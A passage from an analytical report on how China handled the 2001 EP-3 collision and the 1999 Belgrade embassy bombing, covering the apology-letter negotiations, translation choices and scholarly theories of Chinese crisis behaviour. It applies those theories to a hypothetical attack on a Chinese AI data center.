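By then the leadership had settled on a position. Zhou Wenzhong, the assistant foreign minister, received the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, on Sunday evening. Prueher, a retired admiral and naval aviator, remembers Zhou making five points, all of which he rejected: the Americans had invaded Chinese airspace, rammed a Chinese plane and landed without permission, and they had to apologize and pay reparations.

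The delay probably reflected confusion more than calculation. At a seminar in Beijing some years later, Chinese participants told Blair that officials had not known what to do, partly because five reports from Hainan conflicted. Prueher explains the delay by saying that Chinese officials want an agreed plan before they talk to anyone.

China's top leaders stayed out of reach for much longer. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* (2026) that the White House was frustrated because neither Jiang Zemin nor his foreign and defense ministers would come to the phone. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counselor, remembers a three-day wait for a response, much like the one after the Belgrade bombing. But Zhou was meeting Ambassador Prueher from the first evening, so there was a working channel even while Americans who expected leaders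 to speak directly heard nothing from them.

### The crew in detention

The Foreign Ministry said the crew were not under arrest and promised that American officials could see them on the second day. When Brigadier General Neal Sealock, the defense attaché, arrived on Hainan on Monday, officers there refused to let him in. He first saw the crew around midnight on Tuesday 3 April. Johnson concluded that a promise from the Foreign Ministry did not necessarily bind the military. The US-Chinese consular treaty gave China up to four days to report a detention and two more to allow a visit, so the delay that angered Washington was within the treaty's limits.

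Sealock made four more visits by 10 April. The crew members had very different experiences. Osborn says his interrogators questioned him for eight hours at a time, deprived him of sleep and nearly convinced him that he would stand trial for murder and espionage. Jeremy Crandall, the lowest-ranking person on board, remembers good-natured interpreters, card games and boredom. The interrogators evidently concentrated on Osborn, who could have admitted fault for the collision.

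In the United States, people tied yellow ribbons to trees and held vigils near the Chinese embassy, and reporters began to call the crew hostages. Bush administration officials avoided the word in public. In private, when Chinese contacts suggested to Moriarty that Beijing was handling this crisis much better than the last one, he replied that it looked as if they were holding people hostage.

### Jiang's demands and his trip to Latin America

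On 3 April Jiang said publicly that the United States bore full responsibility and must apologize and stop its reconnaissance flights along China's coast. Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* lists four conditions that Jiang had set out by the following day: an apology, an explanation, compensation and an end to the flights.

Tang presented these demands a little differently when he met Prueher on 4 April. By his own account, he told the ambassador that China would release the crew only after an apology. He also demanded that the flights stop at once, but did not make this a condition of the release. This left room for an agreement on the crew while the flights continued.

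Jiang left that day for a long-planned tour of six Latin American countries. Before going, he put Vice President Hu Jintao in charge of the crisis and told Tang to take personal responsibility for the diplomacy. Wilder took the trip as a sign that Jiang did not want a crisis, since a leader who feared one would have stayed at home.

Johnson remembers the trip as an obstacle because Qian, who was traveling with Jiang, would not take Powell's calls. He says the process almost stopped until Jiang returned to Beijing, which he thinks was on 9 April. He must be wrong about the date. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 April, 2001* (2001) summarizes an Associated Press report from 11 April that places Jiang in Montevideo, where he declined to comment on the decision to release the crew. Tang also describes constant negotiation from 5 to 10 April, with eleven meetings between Zhou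 and Prueher. The leadership could therefore complete a deal while Jiang was abroad, though he presumably approved it.

Jiang also used the tour to hint at a compromise. At home he had demanded an apology, using the formal word *daoqian*. In Chile, around 5 April, he remarked that people in many countries say "excuse me" when they bump into each other in the street. Wilder's analysts told Bush that this meant Jiang would accept something less than a formal apology. They were right, although Jiang and other officials continued to demand an apology in public.

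### How the authorities held back protest

This time the authorities did not allow crowds to gather outside American missions. Tang writes that people online called for demonstrations at the US embassy and even a trial of the crew. According to Wilder, censors immediately deleted calls for attacks on American missions. The Congressional Research Service also found that the government censored inflammatory posts and controlled the state media, and that there were no fierce demonstrations. At Fudan University, Shen's office tried to keep students and staff calm so that exchanges with American universities could continue.

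People could still express anger, but through official channels and mainly as sympathy for Wang. The authorities organized a two-week search for him that, by Tang's figures, involved more than 100,000 people, 113 warship missions and 115 flights. China declined an American offer to help. Wang's widow, Ruan Guoqin, wrote to Bush on 6 April to demand that he act fairly, and the defense minister, Chi Haotian, visited her. On 14 April the navy declared Wang a revolutionary martyr, and Jiang later awarded him the title "Guardian of the Air and Seas".

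Wilder thinks Chinese leaders needed a period of mourning before they could release the American crew. The dates only partly support this. The search for Wang and the publicity began at once, but the crew left two days before the search ended and Wang was declared a martyr. The formal honors were therefore not a precondition for the release, though they may have helped the leaders defend it afterwards.

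Beijing also had reasons to avoid protests like those of 1999. It was bidding for the 2008 Summer Olympics and had not yet completed its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the United States was its largest trading partner. Prueher believes these interests made Beijing's reaction more measured. Holding the crew also let the government show its public that it was pressuring Washington.

### From "regret" to "very sorry"

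For the first two days the negotiators argued about who had hit whom. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had served on Clinton's National Security Council, happened to be in Beijing and told Prueher that the Chinese would never admit fault. Prueher then persuaded Secretary of State Colin Powell to leave blame out of the talks. Prueher also used two private contacts close to Jiang when he thought the Foreign Ministry was not passing on his messages accurately.

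The American government mostly avoided military pressure. Three US warships stayed near Hainan at first, which annoyed Tang, but an article on the *People's Daily* website on 3 April welcomed the decision to withdraw them. Blair later offered to send an aircraft carrier. Prueher declined because he feared it would prolong the dispute, according to *The EP-3 Standoff and Diplomatic Resolution (2001)* (2019), a chapter in a book on the history of China's navy.

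The table shows how American wording changed. It gives American dates for public statements and Beijing dates for drafts. The drafts' wording is approximate because the source, Tang's memoir, describes them in Chinese.

| Date | American officials in public | Draft letters, according to Tang |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Blair says that a Chinese fighter bumped into the EP-3. He offers no regret. | |
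| 2 April | Bush asks for access to the crew and offers to help search for Wang. | |
| 3 April | Bush says it is time for the crew to come home. Powell expresses "regret" for the loss of the pilot. | |
| 4 April | Powell repeats his regret and sends Qian a letter outlining a settlement. | |
| 5 April | Bush says, "I regret that a Chinese pilot is missing." | The first draft expresses only "concern" over the pilot. |
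| 6 April | | The second offers regret to Wang's family and comrades but refuses to apologize. The third goes further, and the Americans call it final. |
| 7 April | | The fourth accepts an apology to the Chinese people but asks to remove the plane by 7 May. |
| 8 April | Powell says "we're sorry" that Wang was lost. He, Vice President Dick Cheney and National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice all rule out an apology. | The fifth says "very sorry", thanks China for its treatment of the crew and drops the 7 May deadline. The sixth makes small changes. |
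| 11 April | Powell says there was "nothing to apologize for". | Prueher delivers the final letter, which says "very sorry" twice. |

American officials never used the word "apologize", but their position softened considerably in ten days. By 8 April Powell had admitted on television that the EP-3 had violated Chinese airspace, though he blamed the emergency. The admission committed the United States to nothing, since any plane in such trouble would have had to land.

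Tang says that the fifth draft basically met China's demands, yet three more days passed before Prueher delivered the letter. The surveillance flights were apparently one reason, and some accounts blamed them for the failure to settle over the weekend of 7–8 April, according to an Agence France-Presse dispatch summarized by the Nautilus Institute. American negotiators added a sentence about the flights very late to help reach a deal.

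### The letter of 11 April

Prueher addressed the letter to Tang and signed it himself. Powell had wanted to keep his own name and Bush's off it, and Prueher recalls Powell joking that they could attribute it to "that stupid ambassador". The text is in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001).

The letter first reports that Bush and Powell had expressed "sincere regret" over the missing pilot and plane. It then asks Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family "that we are very sorry for their loss". About the collision, it says only that the full picture is still unclear. It says the EP-3 landed "after following international emergency procedures" and that the Americans are "very sorry" the plane entered Chinese airspace and landed without "verbal clearance". It also thanks China for looking after the crew.

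The second half covers the next steps. The Americans expect the crew to leave as soon as possible, and the two sides will meet on 18 April to discuss the causes of the collision, how to avoid another and the return of the plane. In the late addition about the flights, the Americans "acknowledge" that China intends to bring up US reconnaissance near its coast at that meeting.

Tang says that in the fifth draft the Americans admitted entering Chinese territory "without permission". In the final letter's passage on the landing, they mentioned only the lack of spoken clearance, directly after saying that the crew had followed the rules. Either the sixth draft restored a milder phrase or Tang remembers the fifth as more favorable to China than it was.

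#### Four ways to say sorry in Chinese

English speakers say "I'm sorry" both to apologize and to offer condolences, so the letter could use the same phrase for a pilot's death and an unauthorized landing. A Chinese translator had to choose among several expressions:

- *Wanxi* expresses sorrow or regret that something sad has happened. It does not suggest that the speaker caused it.
- *Baoqian* means to be sorry for something and is closer to an apology.
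- *Shenbiao qianyi* means to express deep regret or apology. A language expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'Very Sorry' Proves to Be Key Phrase* called it "flexible, fuzzy".
- *Daoqian* means to apologize formally and accept blame. This was the word that Jiang had demanded.

The last three all contain the character *qian*, which implies that the speaker is at fault. Part of the character means to owe something or fall short. The same expert saw little strict difference between *baoqian* and *daoqian*, but thought the crisis could not have been resolved without *qian*.

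The US embassy issued its own Chinese version, and the state media translated the English text for themselves. The comparison below uses the account in Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation*:

| English letter | American Chinese version | Chinese media |
|---|---|---|
| "very sorry for their loss" | *feichang wanxi*, extreme sorrow or sympathy | *shenbiao qianyi*, deep apology or regret |
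| "very sorry" about entering and landing without verbal clearance | *feichang baoqian*, extremely sorry | *shenbiao qianyi*, deep apology or regret |

The American version used *wanxi* for the "sincere regret" over Wang's disappearance. In both Chinese-language versions, the United States accepted some fault for the landing, and the versions differed most over Wang's death. The Americans offered condolences, but readers of the Chinese press saw something close to an apology.

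The 2019 chapter says the embassy's version used only *wanxi*. The two press accounts are probably more reliable here, since both describe an American version containing *feichang baoqian*. In all three accounts, the Chinese version was more apologetic than the American one.

In a memoir that The Wire China quotes, Tang says that he had experienced linguists polish the translation, and that they concluded that "sorry" expresses an apology when one government says it to another. Leigh-Wai Doo, a former Honolulu councilman who went to Hainan on his own initiative, believes that officials there got the idea from a dictionary he showed them. This is hard to believe, because the ministry had its own experts working on the question.

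#### How each side claimed success

The United States wrote "very sorry" twice in its letter but did not accept responsibility for the collision, so Powell and Tang each had something true to cite. When Tang received the letter, he told Prueher that he had noted both uses of the phrase and that China would release the crew on humanitarian grounds. *People's Daily* announced that China's firm struggle had forced Washington to abandon its rude attitude.

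The two sides also read the sentence about surveillance differently. According to the Agence France-Presse dispatch, Beijing said its demand for an end to the flights had been met. An American official replied that the United States had accepted only that China would raise the subject, and that a promise to look for ways to avoid future collisions implied more flights. The American reading is much closer to the text. Tang must have known this, since he repeated the demand while accepting the letter.

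Some people in China were openly dissatisfied. A company manager told the website of *People's Daily* that American leaders should pay compensation and apologize on live television. Military officers whom Mulvenon interviewed said the crew had gone home without Washington agreeing to any of Jiang's four conditions. They were right if only a formal apology counts, which shows how much the settlement depended on the translation.

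The crew left Hainan on the morning of 12 April. The next day Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld showed reporters a January video of Wang's fighter about 20 feet from an American plane. Beijing had not wanted such footage made public, according to Prueher, and Washington released this video only after the crew were safe.

### The plane and the bill

Talks about the plane opened in Beijing on 18 April and ended the next day without agreement. The United States sent a Pentagon delegation. China put a Foreign Ministry official, Lu Shumin, in charge of its side and refused to use the military consultation agreement the two countries had signed in 1998. Tang complains that the Americans arrived blaming China and demanding the plane back immediately. Zhou and Prueher resumed their own meetings on 23 April and within days agreed that American technicians could inspect the EP-3.

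The technicians found that they could repair the EP-3, and the Pentagon wanted to fly it home as the cheapest and fastest solution. The Americans offered to carry Chinese observers and leave the spying equipment switched off, but China refused. Tang writes that if the repaired plane had flown away, it would have looked as if nothing had happened, and that the Chinese people would not have tolerated this.

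Prueher, by contrast, says Chinese officials had privately told him that the plane could fly out at the end of May, then changed their minds because Rumsfeld's envoy tried to dictate terms. Tang does not mention such an offer. He agrees that the Pentagon's manner caused offense, but he also blames the renewed American surveillance flights, and the Congressional Research Service places China's refusal after those flights resumed. The two explanations are compatible if the private offer was real and the flights made it politically impossible to honor.

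On 29 May the US embassy announced that technicians would take the plane apart. They worked on Hainan in the second half of June, and on 3 July a chartered Russian cargo plane carried away the fuselage. The contract to dismantle and recover the EP-3 cost the Pentagon up to $5.8 million, not including reassembly and repairs. Both governments got part of what they wanted, since Washington recovered its plane and Beijing prevented it from leaving under its own power.

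China and the United States never agreed on compensation. On 30 June China sent a bill for about $1 million, which included the cost of detaining the crew. In August the Pentagon offered $34,567, called the sum non-negotiable and sent it to the embassy in Beijing. The Chinese government rejected the offer. Members of the US House of Representatives had meanwhile proposed to forbid payment for the crew's detention or the plane's return.

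### The surveillance flights resume

The United States resumed reconnaissance flights off China's coast on 7 May, a little over five weeks after the collision, with an Air Force RC-135. Tang and the Congressional Research Service both give this date, though Blair remembers a pause of "a couple of months". Blair says he never considered ending the flights, partly because stopping would have meant that China had driven the Americans away. His command planned to have fighters close by when the flights resumed.

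China sent fighters to follow the American planes. Blair says their pilots immediately flew with much better discipline than before the collision, so Washington may have gained the safer interceptions it had asked for in December. Beijing did not get the end to surveillance that Jiang had demanded on 3 April. It had already released the crew, and its only clear penalty for the new flights was refusing to let the EP-3 fly home.

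The Chinese government did not break off the talks about the plane or postpone Bush's visit. On 28 June, while technicians were still dismantling the EP-3, Tang and Powell spoke by telephone for the first time. They discussed Iraq and Bush's plans for October, and Powell accepted an invitation to China. Tang does not mention the surveillance flights in his account of the call.

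## The view that Beijing contains such crises from the top

Relations between Washington and Beijing began to recover within months of each incident. One explanation is that China's top leaders kept both disputes within limits they had set. On this view, their angry language and demands were sincere, but they wanted a settlement from the start and made everything else serve that goal.

Much of the record fits this view. Beijing's language was fierce, but China did not use force in either crisis, and it could restart the talks and military contacts it suspended in May 1999 whenever it chose. In 2001 Washington cut more contacts than Beijing did. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo notes in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (U.S. Institute of Peace, 2008) that the Bush administration told its officials not to socialize with Chinese officials, and that Rumsfeld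 later imposed what amounted to an embargo on military exchanges. Both times, Beijing ended the acute phase once American officials had said something it could present at home as an apology.

Scholars who have studied both crises disagree, however, about why the leaders held back and how much control they really had.

### An old rule of restraint

The Carnegie volume that Swaine edited with Zhang Tuosheng came out of joint American and Chinese research, including a February 2004 conference in Beijing. Several of its Chinese contributors argue that their leaders follow a maxim Mao Zedong used during the war against Japan, *youli, youli, youjie* ("on just grounds, to our advantage, and with restraint"). As Swaine explains it, China should not attack unless attacked, but should then strike back. It should avoid decisive fights it is not sure of winning, unless holding back would be worse. It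 should also choose goals within its strength and stop once it has reached them.

The leaders apparently used the same formula in April 2001. According to Wu Xinbo, after Jiang's public demands of 3 April they agreed to struggle firmly for China's dignity but to use "reason, advantage, and restraint" and look for an early solution. They also ranked their aims. The first was an apology from Washington, after which the crew could leave, which officials shortened to "you apologize, we release the crew members". The return of the plane came next, and compensation and an end to the surveillance flights came last. This would explain why Tang did not make an end to the flights a condition for the crew's release.

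Beijing also directed press coverage. Wu Xinbo, drawing on Zhang Tuosheng's chapter in the Carnegie volume, reports that the Party's propaganda department sent out instructions on the evening of 3 April on how to cover the collision.

Wu Baiyi's chapter in the same volume is the fullest inside account of 1999, and Wu Xinbo relies on it to describe a second leadership meeting on the afternoon of 9 May. By then the protests had grown larger than the leaders expected. At the meeting they arranged Hu Jintao's televised speech, told universities and education officials to escort the demonstrators, and sent more police to the missions of NATO countries. They also chose the suspensions that the government announced the next day, and allowed the Beijing city authorities to approve students' applications to demonstrate. These permits let the protests continue lawfully, and from 10 May they also gave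 the police grounds to turn away anyone without one.

Even the buses that carried students to the embassy district may have been a precaution. Wu Xinbo says the authorities provided them so that students would not march through the city, where laid-off workers might have joined them with their own complaints.

Wu Baiyi also gives an innocent reason for Jiang's refusal to speak to Clinton. In Swaine's summary, Chinese officials feared that a "negative conversation" between the presidents would end in an impasse, and the Americans wrongly took the delay as a hostile signal. Wu Baiyi adds that Beijing raised the rank of the officials who spoke for it, from Wang Yingfan to Tang to Hu, to show how serious the matter was. Swaine places this in the EP-3 incident, but it probably happened in 1999, because Wu Baiyi's chapter is about 1999 and the official who first received the American ambassador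 in 2001 was Zhou Wenzhong.

These accounts deserve some caution because they come mainly from Chinese scholars and unnamed Chinese officials, who had reason to make their leaders look prudent. They also suggest that Beijing did not always set limits early. According to Wu Xinbo, Beijing had no clear approach until the third day of the 2001 crisis. By then, Jiang had already said publicly that the flights must stop, which Wu regards as a reaction to Bush's stern public statement of 2 April.

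Swaine says that China also followed the maxim when it went to war in Korea, with India in 1962 and with Vietnam in 1979. In each case Chinese leaders first tried diplomacy, then decided what would make them fight, issued warnings, and attacked when the other side ignored the warnings. In 1999 and 2001 they never went beyond diplomacy. Chinese participants at the 2004 conference insisted that their leaders had become much more cautious since Mao and Deng Xiaoping, and now considered force only if core interests were at stake, other options had run out or the provocation was extreme. Swaine thinks this is probably accurate as a broad statement, but says it is hard to know when those conditions apply.

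### Kai He's political survival-prospect model

In *China's foreign policy crises after the Cold War*, the political scientist Kai He instead criticizes the Carnegie volume for listing six sets of variables that influence crisis behavior without establishing which matters most. As a result, he argues, the volume cannot explain why China pressed hard in some crises and gave way in others.

His own model has three variables: the severity of the crisis, the leaders' authority at home, and the pressure on China from abroad. He assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power, and that these variables determine how secure they feel. He then applies prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, according to which people tend to protect what they have when they see themselves as ahead and gamble to recover when they see themselves as losing. He therefore expects Chinese leaders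 to calm a crisis when they feel secure and to escalate it when they feel threatened.

Kai He sorts the possible responses into four types and gives an example of each:

- military coercion, as in the missile tests of the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis
- diplomatic coercion, as after the embassy bombing
- conditional accommodation, as after the Hainan collision
- full accommodation, as in 1993, when China let inspectors search the *Yinhe*, a cargo ship that Washington suspected of carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran

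The forms of coercion count as risky choices, and the forms of accommodation as cautious ones. The model's predictions are clearest when all three variables point to the same kind of choice. The ratings in the table come from applying his variables to the known facts of each crisis and are not his own scores.

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Hainan, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High. Three people died, and the leaders believed the attack was deliberate. | Lower. One pilot died in what the leaders judged to be an accident. |
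| Authority at home | Mixed. Jiang had consolidated his power, but critics thought him soft on Washington. | Fairly high. Jiang felt able to leave for Latin America on the fourth day. |
| Pressure from abroad | High. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, and Clinton had turned down China's trade offer. | Mixed. Bush issued public warnings, but China held the crew and the plane. |
| Prediction | Coercion | Accommodation |
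| Kai He's description of the outcome | Diplomatic coercion | Conditional accommodation |

The model's predictions match Kai He's descriptions of the two crises, but it depends mostly on severity to distinguish them. Kai He places both crises after Jiang had consolidated his power, so Jiang's authority may have changed little between them. One could also reasonably rate foreign pressure in 2001 as high, since Bush had called China a strategic competitor and three American warships stayed near Hainan for the first days.

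His descriptions of the outcomes are also debatable. In 1999 China postponed or suspended particular contacts with the United States, and its ambassador stayed in Washington, but he says China cut off diplomatic and military contacts. In 2001, when he says China was accommodating, it held the American crew until it received a suitable letter, which many people would call coercion. If the two responses were more alike than his labels suggest, there is less of a difference for the model to explain.

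Kai He's model only partly supports the idea of control from the top. Senior leaders make the decisions, but he describes them as "relatively passive and reactive", with their situation pushing them toward caution or risk. The model also leaves out bargaining between the two governments, and he says it indicates only the general direction of Chinese behavior, not what China will do on a particular day.

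### Protest as a signal to Washington

In Jessica Chen Weiss's account, the leaders were far more active. In *Powerful Patriots* (2008), a doctoral thesis based on a year of fieldwork and more than 100 interviews, Weiss examines why authoritarian governments sometimes allow protests against foreign countries and sometimes forbid them. She argues that such protests can help a government bargain.

She starts from the familiar argument that elected leaders can make a tough position believable by telling a foreign government that voters or the legislature will punish any concession. Authoritarian leaders don't face that kind of election, but they do have to worry about crowds. People who gather to denounce a foreign country may discover that they share grievances against their own government, and the larger a protest grows, the harder it is to stop. Leaders who allow one are taking a risk, which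 shows that they care about the dispute, and they also make it harder for themselves to give in. The foreign government then has a reason to offer something, because otherwise it may face either a standoff or the fall of the leaders it is dealing with.

Weiss says this works only if the foreign government prefers the current leaders to whoever would probably replace them. She thinks this is usually true, because nationalist protests would tend to bring a more aggressive government to power.

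Forbidding protest, by contrast, sends a credible signal of reassurance and leaves leaders freer to compromise, according to a summary of her 2014 book by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014). She compares the government to traffic lights, according to a review published by the USC U.S.-China Institute. Citizens drive, but the authorities signal when they may start, when they must be careful and when they must stop.

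Belgrade and Hainan are useful for her to compare because the two crises had so much in common. Both times, Jiang was president and Tang was foreign minister, the opponent was the United States, Chinese citizens had died, and Beijing wanted an apology. Students wanted to demonstrate in both cases, but the authorities let them do so in 1999 and stopped them in 2001.

Weiss rejects three common explanations of nationalist protest, which fit that contrast poorly. If protests happen because governments are too weak to prevent them, the Chinese authorities should not have been able to prevent them in 2001. If leaders use protests to distract people from problems at home, it is unclear why they would pass up the chance in 2001. Rivalry between factions might explain either decision, but it is always present, so it cannot explain why the decision changed.

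*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that Beijing's handling of protests in the two crises affected what Americans believed about its resolve. According to Kai He's summary of Weiss's argument, Beijing allowed protests in 1999 to show that China could not be bullied, and stifled them in 2001 to reassure the new Bush administration.

Kai He objects that both incidents involved Chinese deaths and violations of Chinese sovereignty, so leaders with fixed interests should have wanted to show the same resolve each time. But according to Wu Xinbo's report, the leaders believed the bombing was intentional and concluded from the first reports that the collision was an accident. They could have had the same interests in both years and still thought only the bombing called for a show of resolve.

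This answer weakens the comparison, though, because protest management was not the only important difference between the two crises. In 2001 Beijing held an American crew, which gave it leverage it had lacked in 1999. Wu Xinbo also says the leaders had learned from the large demonstrations of 1999, so their 2001 decision was partly a result of the 1999 one.

The American response offers mixed support. Ambassador Sasser apologized on the morning of 8 May 1999, before the first crowds gathered, so protest cannot explain his apology. Clinton apologized publicly after two days of violence at American missions, which may have hastened his apology. In 2001 there were no crowds, but Jim Moriarty at the US embassy still complained that Beijing seemed to be holding the crew hostage.

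Weiss's argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing had everything under control. A protest that the authorities could stop at any moment would carry no risk, so Washington would learn nothing from it. The Diplomat's *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), an interview about her book, presents her work as a challenge to the belief that the Party can take up or drop nationalism at will. If she is right, Beijing gained leverage in 1999 because its control was incomplete. In that case, the violence at American missions is evidence for her argument and against the stronger claim of control from the top.

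### Two cases and several explanations

The three accounts give different reasons for China's milder handling of the 2001 collision. Its leaders may have been following a rule of restraint after an accident, feeling safer in office, or trying to reassure a new American president. These could all be true, and two crises are too few to tell which mattered most. Anyone who knows how both crises ended can also adjust an explanation until it fits. Kai He accepts part of this criticism. He says a foreign policy decision can have several causes, and he offers his model as an alternative to other explanations, not a refutation of them.

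Kai He and Weiss address the shortage of cases by studying more of them. Kai He tests his model on eight crises between 1993 and 2012, including disputes with Japan and the Philippines, and then briefly on two from 2014. Weiss compares years when China allowed anti-Japanese protests, such as 1985 and 2005, with years when it banned them, such as 1990 and 1996. This makes it less likely that either theory only reflects peculiarities of 1999 and 2001. But none of Kai He's eight main cases was a foreign attack on Chinese soil, and China used military coercion in only one of them. The additional cases are better evidence of how Beijing handles diplomatic disputes than of how it would respond to a missile attack.

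A more serious difficulty is that Washington kept making concessions, so China's leaders may never have had to find out where their limits were. Wu Xinbo treats 10 May as the turning point in 1999 because the Clinton administration began to meet China's demands that day. For 2001 he chooses 4 April, when the State Department had taken over the negotiations and Powell sent his letter of regret. Nobody knows what Beijing would have done if Clinton had refused to apologize, or if Bush had kept warships near Hainan and said only that he wanted his crew back.

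The timing gives defenders of the view a partial answer. Hu called for order on the evening of 9 May 1999, more than a day before Clinton's public apology. On 10 May, before it could have known how far Clinton would go, Beijing announced its suspensions, which did not include trade. The leaders were limiting the dispute while they still considered the American response inadequate.

Beijing also made concessions. In 1999 it rejected the American explanation of the bombing but still agreed to a financial settlement. In 2001, as Wu Xinbo describes it, China reduced its conditions for releasing the crew from several to one, an apology, and then accepted "very sorry" instead. When American surveillance flights resumed that May, the Chinese government refused to let the EP-3 fly home but kept talking. This is probably the best evidence for the view, because Washington had rejected one of Jiang's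 public demands and Beijing still chose not to escalate. But restraint was fairly easy in this case, because the flights were an old practice and nobody died when they resumed.

### After an attack on a data center

None of these scholars wrote about attacks on computing sites. The predictions their arguments imply for such an attack differ more than their accounts of 1999 and 2001 do.

If Chinese leaders behaved as the Carnegie volume describes, the Politburo Standing Committee would meet quickly and agree on a few demands, such as an apology, an investigation and compensation. The Foreign Ministry would speak for the government. China's president might refuse American calls for days, but that would not necessarily mean he was preparing for war. Beijing would suspend talks that mattered more to Washington than to China, and would drop some of its demands as American officials fulfilled others.

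Under the maxim, China should also strike back once attacked. That part had little bearing on the 1999 and 2001 incidents, which Washington called accidents, but it would apply to a kinetic strike on China's AI infrastructure. Leaders who followed it might order a limited military response and then stop. Swaine cites research suggesting that in past conflicts China often paused after its first use of force, sometimes to let the other side back down and sometimes to prepare another attack. American officials would have to guess the reason for a pause.

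Kai He's model leads to a gloomier forecast. A deliberate attack on a site China's leaders considered vital would increase the severity of the crisis and the pressure from abroad. Strong authority at home would be their only remaining reason for caution, so some form of coercion would be likely, though it is hard to tell from the model whether it would be diplomatic or military. Kai He argues that a secure Chinese leadership is less likely to take risks and that a stagnant China might be more dangerous than a rising one. If so, an attack would be most dangerous when the leaders already felt weak, which is also when an attacker might expect them to give in.

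If Weiss is right, American officials should watch for protests outside their diplomatic missions in China. Large permitted protests would mean that Beijing wanted concessions and was making it harder for itself to back down. A ban would suggest that it wanted room to settle. But a ban may not signal restraint. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations notes that Beijing has never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue Chinese nationalists care about most, yet in 1995 and 1996 it held missile tests in the waters around the island. If leaders regarded AI infrastructure in the same way, they could ban protests and still respond militarily.

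Furious official statements would not count against the view, since Beijing issued plenty of them in 1999 and 2001. Better evidence against it would include any of the following:

- China uses force before it has made a demand or given Washington time to answer one.
- Beijing adds new conditions after Washington has met the original ones.
- Military units take steps that the Foreign Ministry did not expect and cannot explain.
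- Crowds keep gathering after the leaders tell them to stop, and the official position hardens to match.
- The leaders begin with measures that are difficult to reverse, such as breaking off diplomatic relations.

A single limited reprisal would be harder to interpret, because leaders in full control of the crisis could order one and still be following Mao's maxim. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory depends on the victim of sabotage accepting its loss, so even a carefully limited reprisal would be a failure for the theory.

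## The view that public anger and the army narrowed the leaders' choices

Jiang Zemin and his colleagues settled both crises while many Chinese people were furious with the United States and the army supplied much of the leaders' information. Some scholars think these pressures left the leaders fewer options than the outcomes suggest. On this view, the leaders did show restraint in 1999 and 2001, but a somewhat worse incident might have pushed them further than they wanted to go.

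### Gries on the anger of 1999

In *Tears of Rage*, the political scientist Peter Gries (2001) studied letters and poems sent to a Chinese newspaper after the embassy bombing and posted on its website. He concluded that the anger was genuine and that the bombing had done lasting damage to the popular image of the United States. The letters and poems are useful evidence of public feeling because, unlike turnout at protests, they can't be explained by the provision of buses and permits.

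In *China's New Nationalism*, a study of how perception and emotion feed this kind of nationalism, Gries finds that many Chinese saw the bombing as the latest in a long series of Western aggressions. A review in *China Perspectives*, *Peter Hays Gries, China's New Nationalism* (2006), quotes his point that "face", or public standing, is a zero-sum game. In Chinese accounts of the country's entry into the UN in 1971, for example, China's gain had to be America's humiliation. If people thought the same way in 1999, a private expression of regret would have helped Jiang little, because the public needed to see Washington give way.

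Gries (2008) makes his clearest argument about policy in his later *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. He says that Western analysts wrongly treated the protests of May 1999 as a show staged by the government. The Communist Party's schools and propaganda helped create popular nationalism, he argues, but the Party no longer controls it. The Party bases its claim to rule partly on defending the nation, so nationalists can accuse it of failing to do so. Its leaders must then either take a tougher line abroad or refuse and lose support at home. They have enough police to stop any demonstration, but they weaken their claim to rule each time they use police against patriots.

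Some of the anger in May 1999 was directed at China's leaders as well as at the United States. The Irish Times' *Embassy bombing strengthens China's hand in US relations* reported that people in Beijing said Washington would retaliate if a Chinese missile destroyed an American embassy, and asked what China was going to do. Some demonstrators said that America would never have dared to do this under Mao, which was also a criticism of Jiang.

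It is harder to show that the anger changed what the leaders did. A French-language review of the same book, *Peter Hays Gries, China's New Nationalism*, says Chinese leaders did have to take popular nationalism into account, but that Gries needs more proof that public opinion plays an important part in foreign policy. Gries's best example in the testimony is from a different dispute. He argues that anti-Japanese feeling had almost halted top-level diplomacy with Japan by the end of Junichiro Koizumi's time as prime minister, although Beijing wanted stable relations for the sake of its economy.

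### What students in Beijing believed

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, in *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today*, objects that Gries's evidence comes from people who chose to write to a newspaper and who may be angrier than everyone else. In August and September 1999, Zhao instead surveyed a random sample of 1,211 students at three leading Beijing universities. He also interviewed 62 people, almost all of them students there. About 75 percent believed that the US government had bombed the embassy deliberately, and 78 percent believed this of NATO or the US military. Fewer than 4 percent agreed that the bombing was a technical error.

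State media coverage of the bombing explains only a little of this. More than half of the students had listened to Voice of America or the BBC, and only 15 percent had used no Western media for news of the bombing. Students who followed Chinese media closely were more likely to think that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose, but the correlation was weak (about 0.21, where 1 is perfect). Many of those interviewed respected American technology and reasoned that a military able to put several missiles into one building must have meant to hit it. About 71 percent of those surveyed agreed that the United States had attacked the embassy because China was not strong enough.

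Earlier reporting of the American apologies might therefore have calmed these students less than Washington assumed. Their years of education may have influenced them more than a week of news coverage. In BBC News' *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy* (2019), Gries himself says the anger makes sense only given that ordinary Chinese had been "socialised to resent the West".

Zhao agrees with Gries that the anger was genuine but thinks it was brief. One of his informants remembered the slogans changing over the four days of protest. The first called for students to give up the English and graduate-school tests they needed for American universities and fight imperialism with all their energy. A later one was to take the English test and fight imperialism in their spare time. By the end, the slogan was to take both tests and fight imperialism from behind enemy lines. When Zhao asked students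 to rate eight national goals, they rated economic goals highest and resisting hegemony lowest.

If Zhao is right, Jiang could look tough for a week, wait for people to calm down and then negotiate. Godwin argues in his chapter of the volume by Scobell and Wortzel that drawing out the talks served Jiang well partly for this reason. But the students Zhao surveyed are a poor guide to the whole country. Of these students, 44 percent had taken the American tests or were preparing for them, so they had an unusually strong personal interest in good relations. The laid-off workers whom the authorities apparently wanted to keep away from the marches had no such interest.

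### The domestic politics of spring 1999

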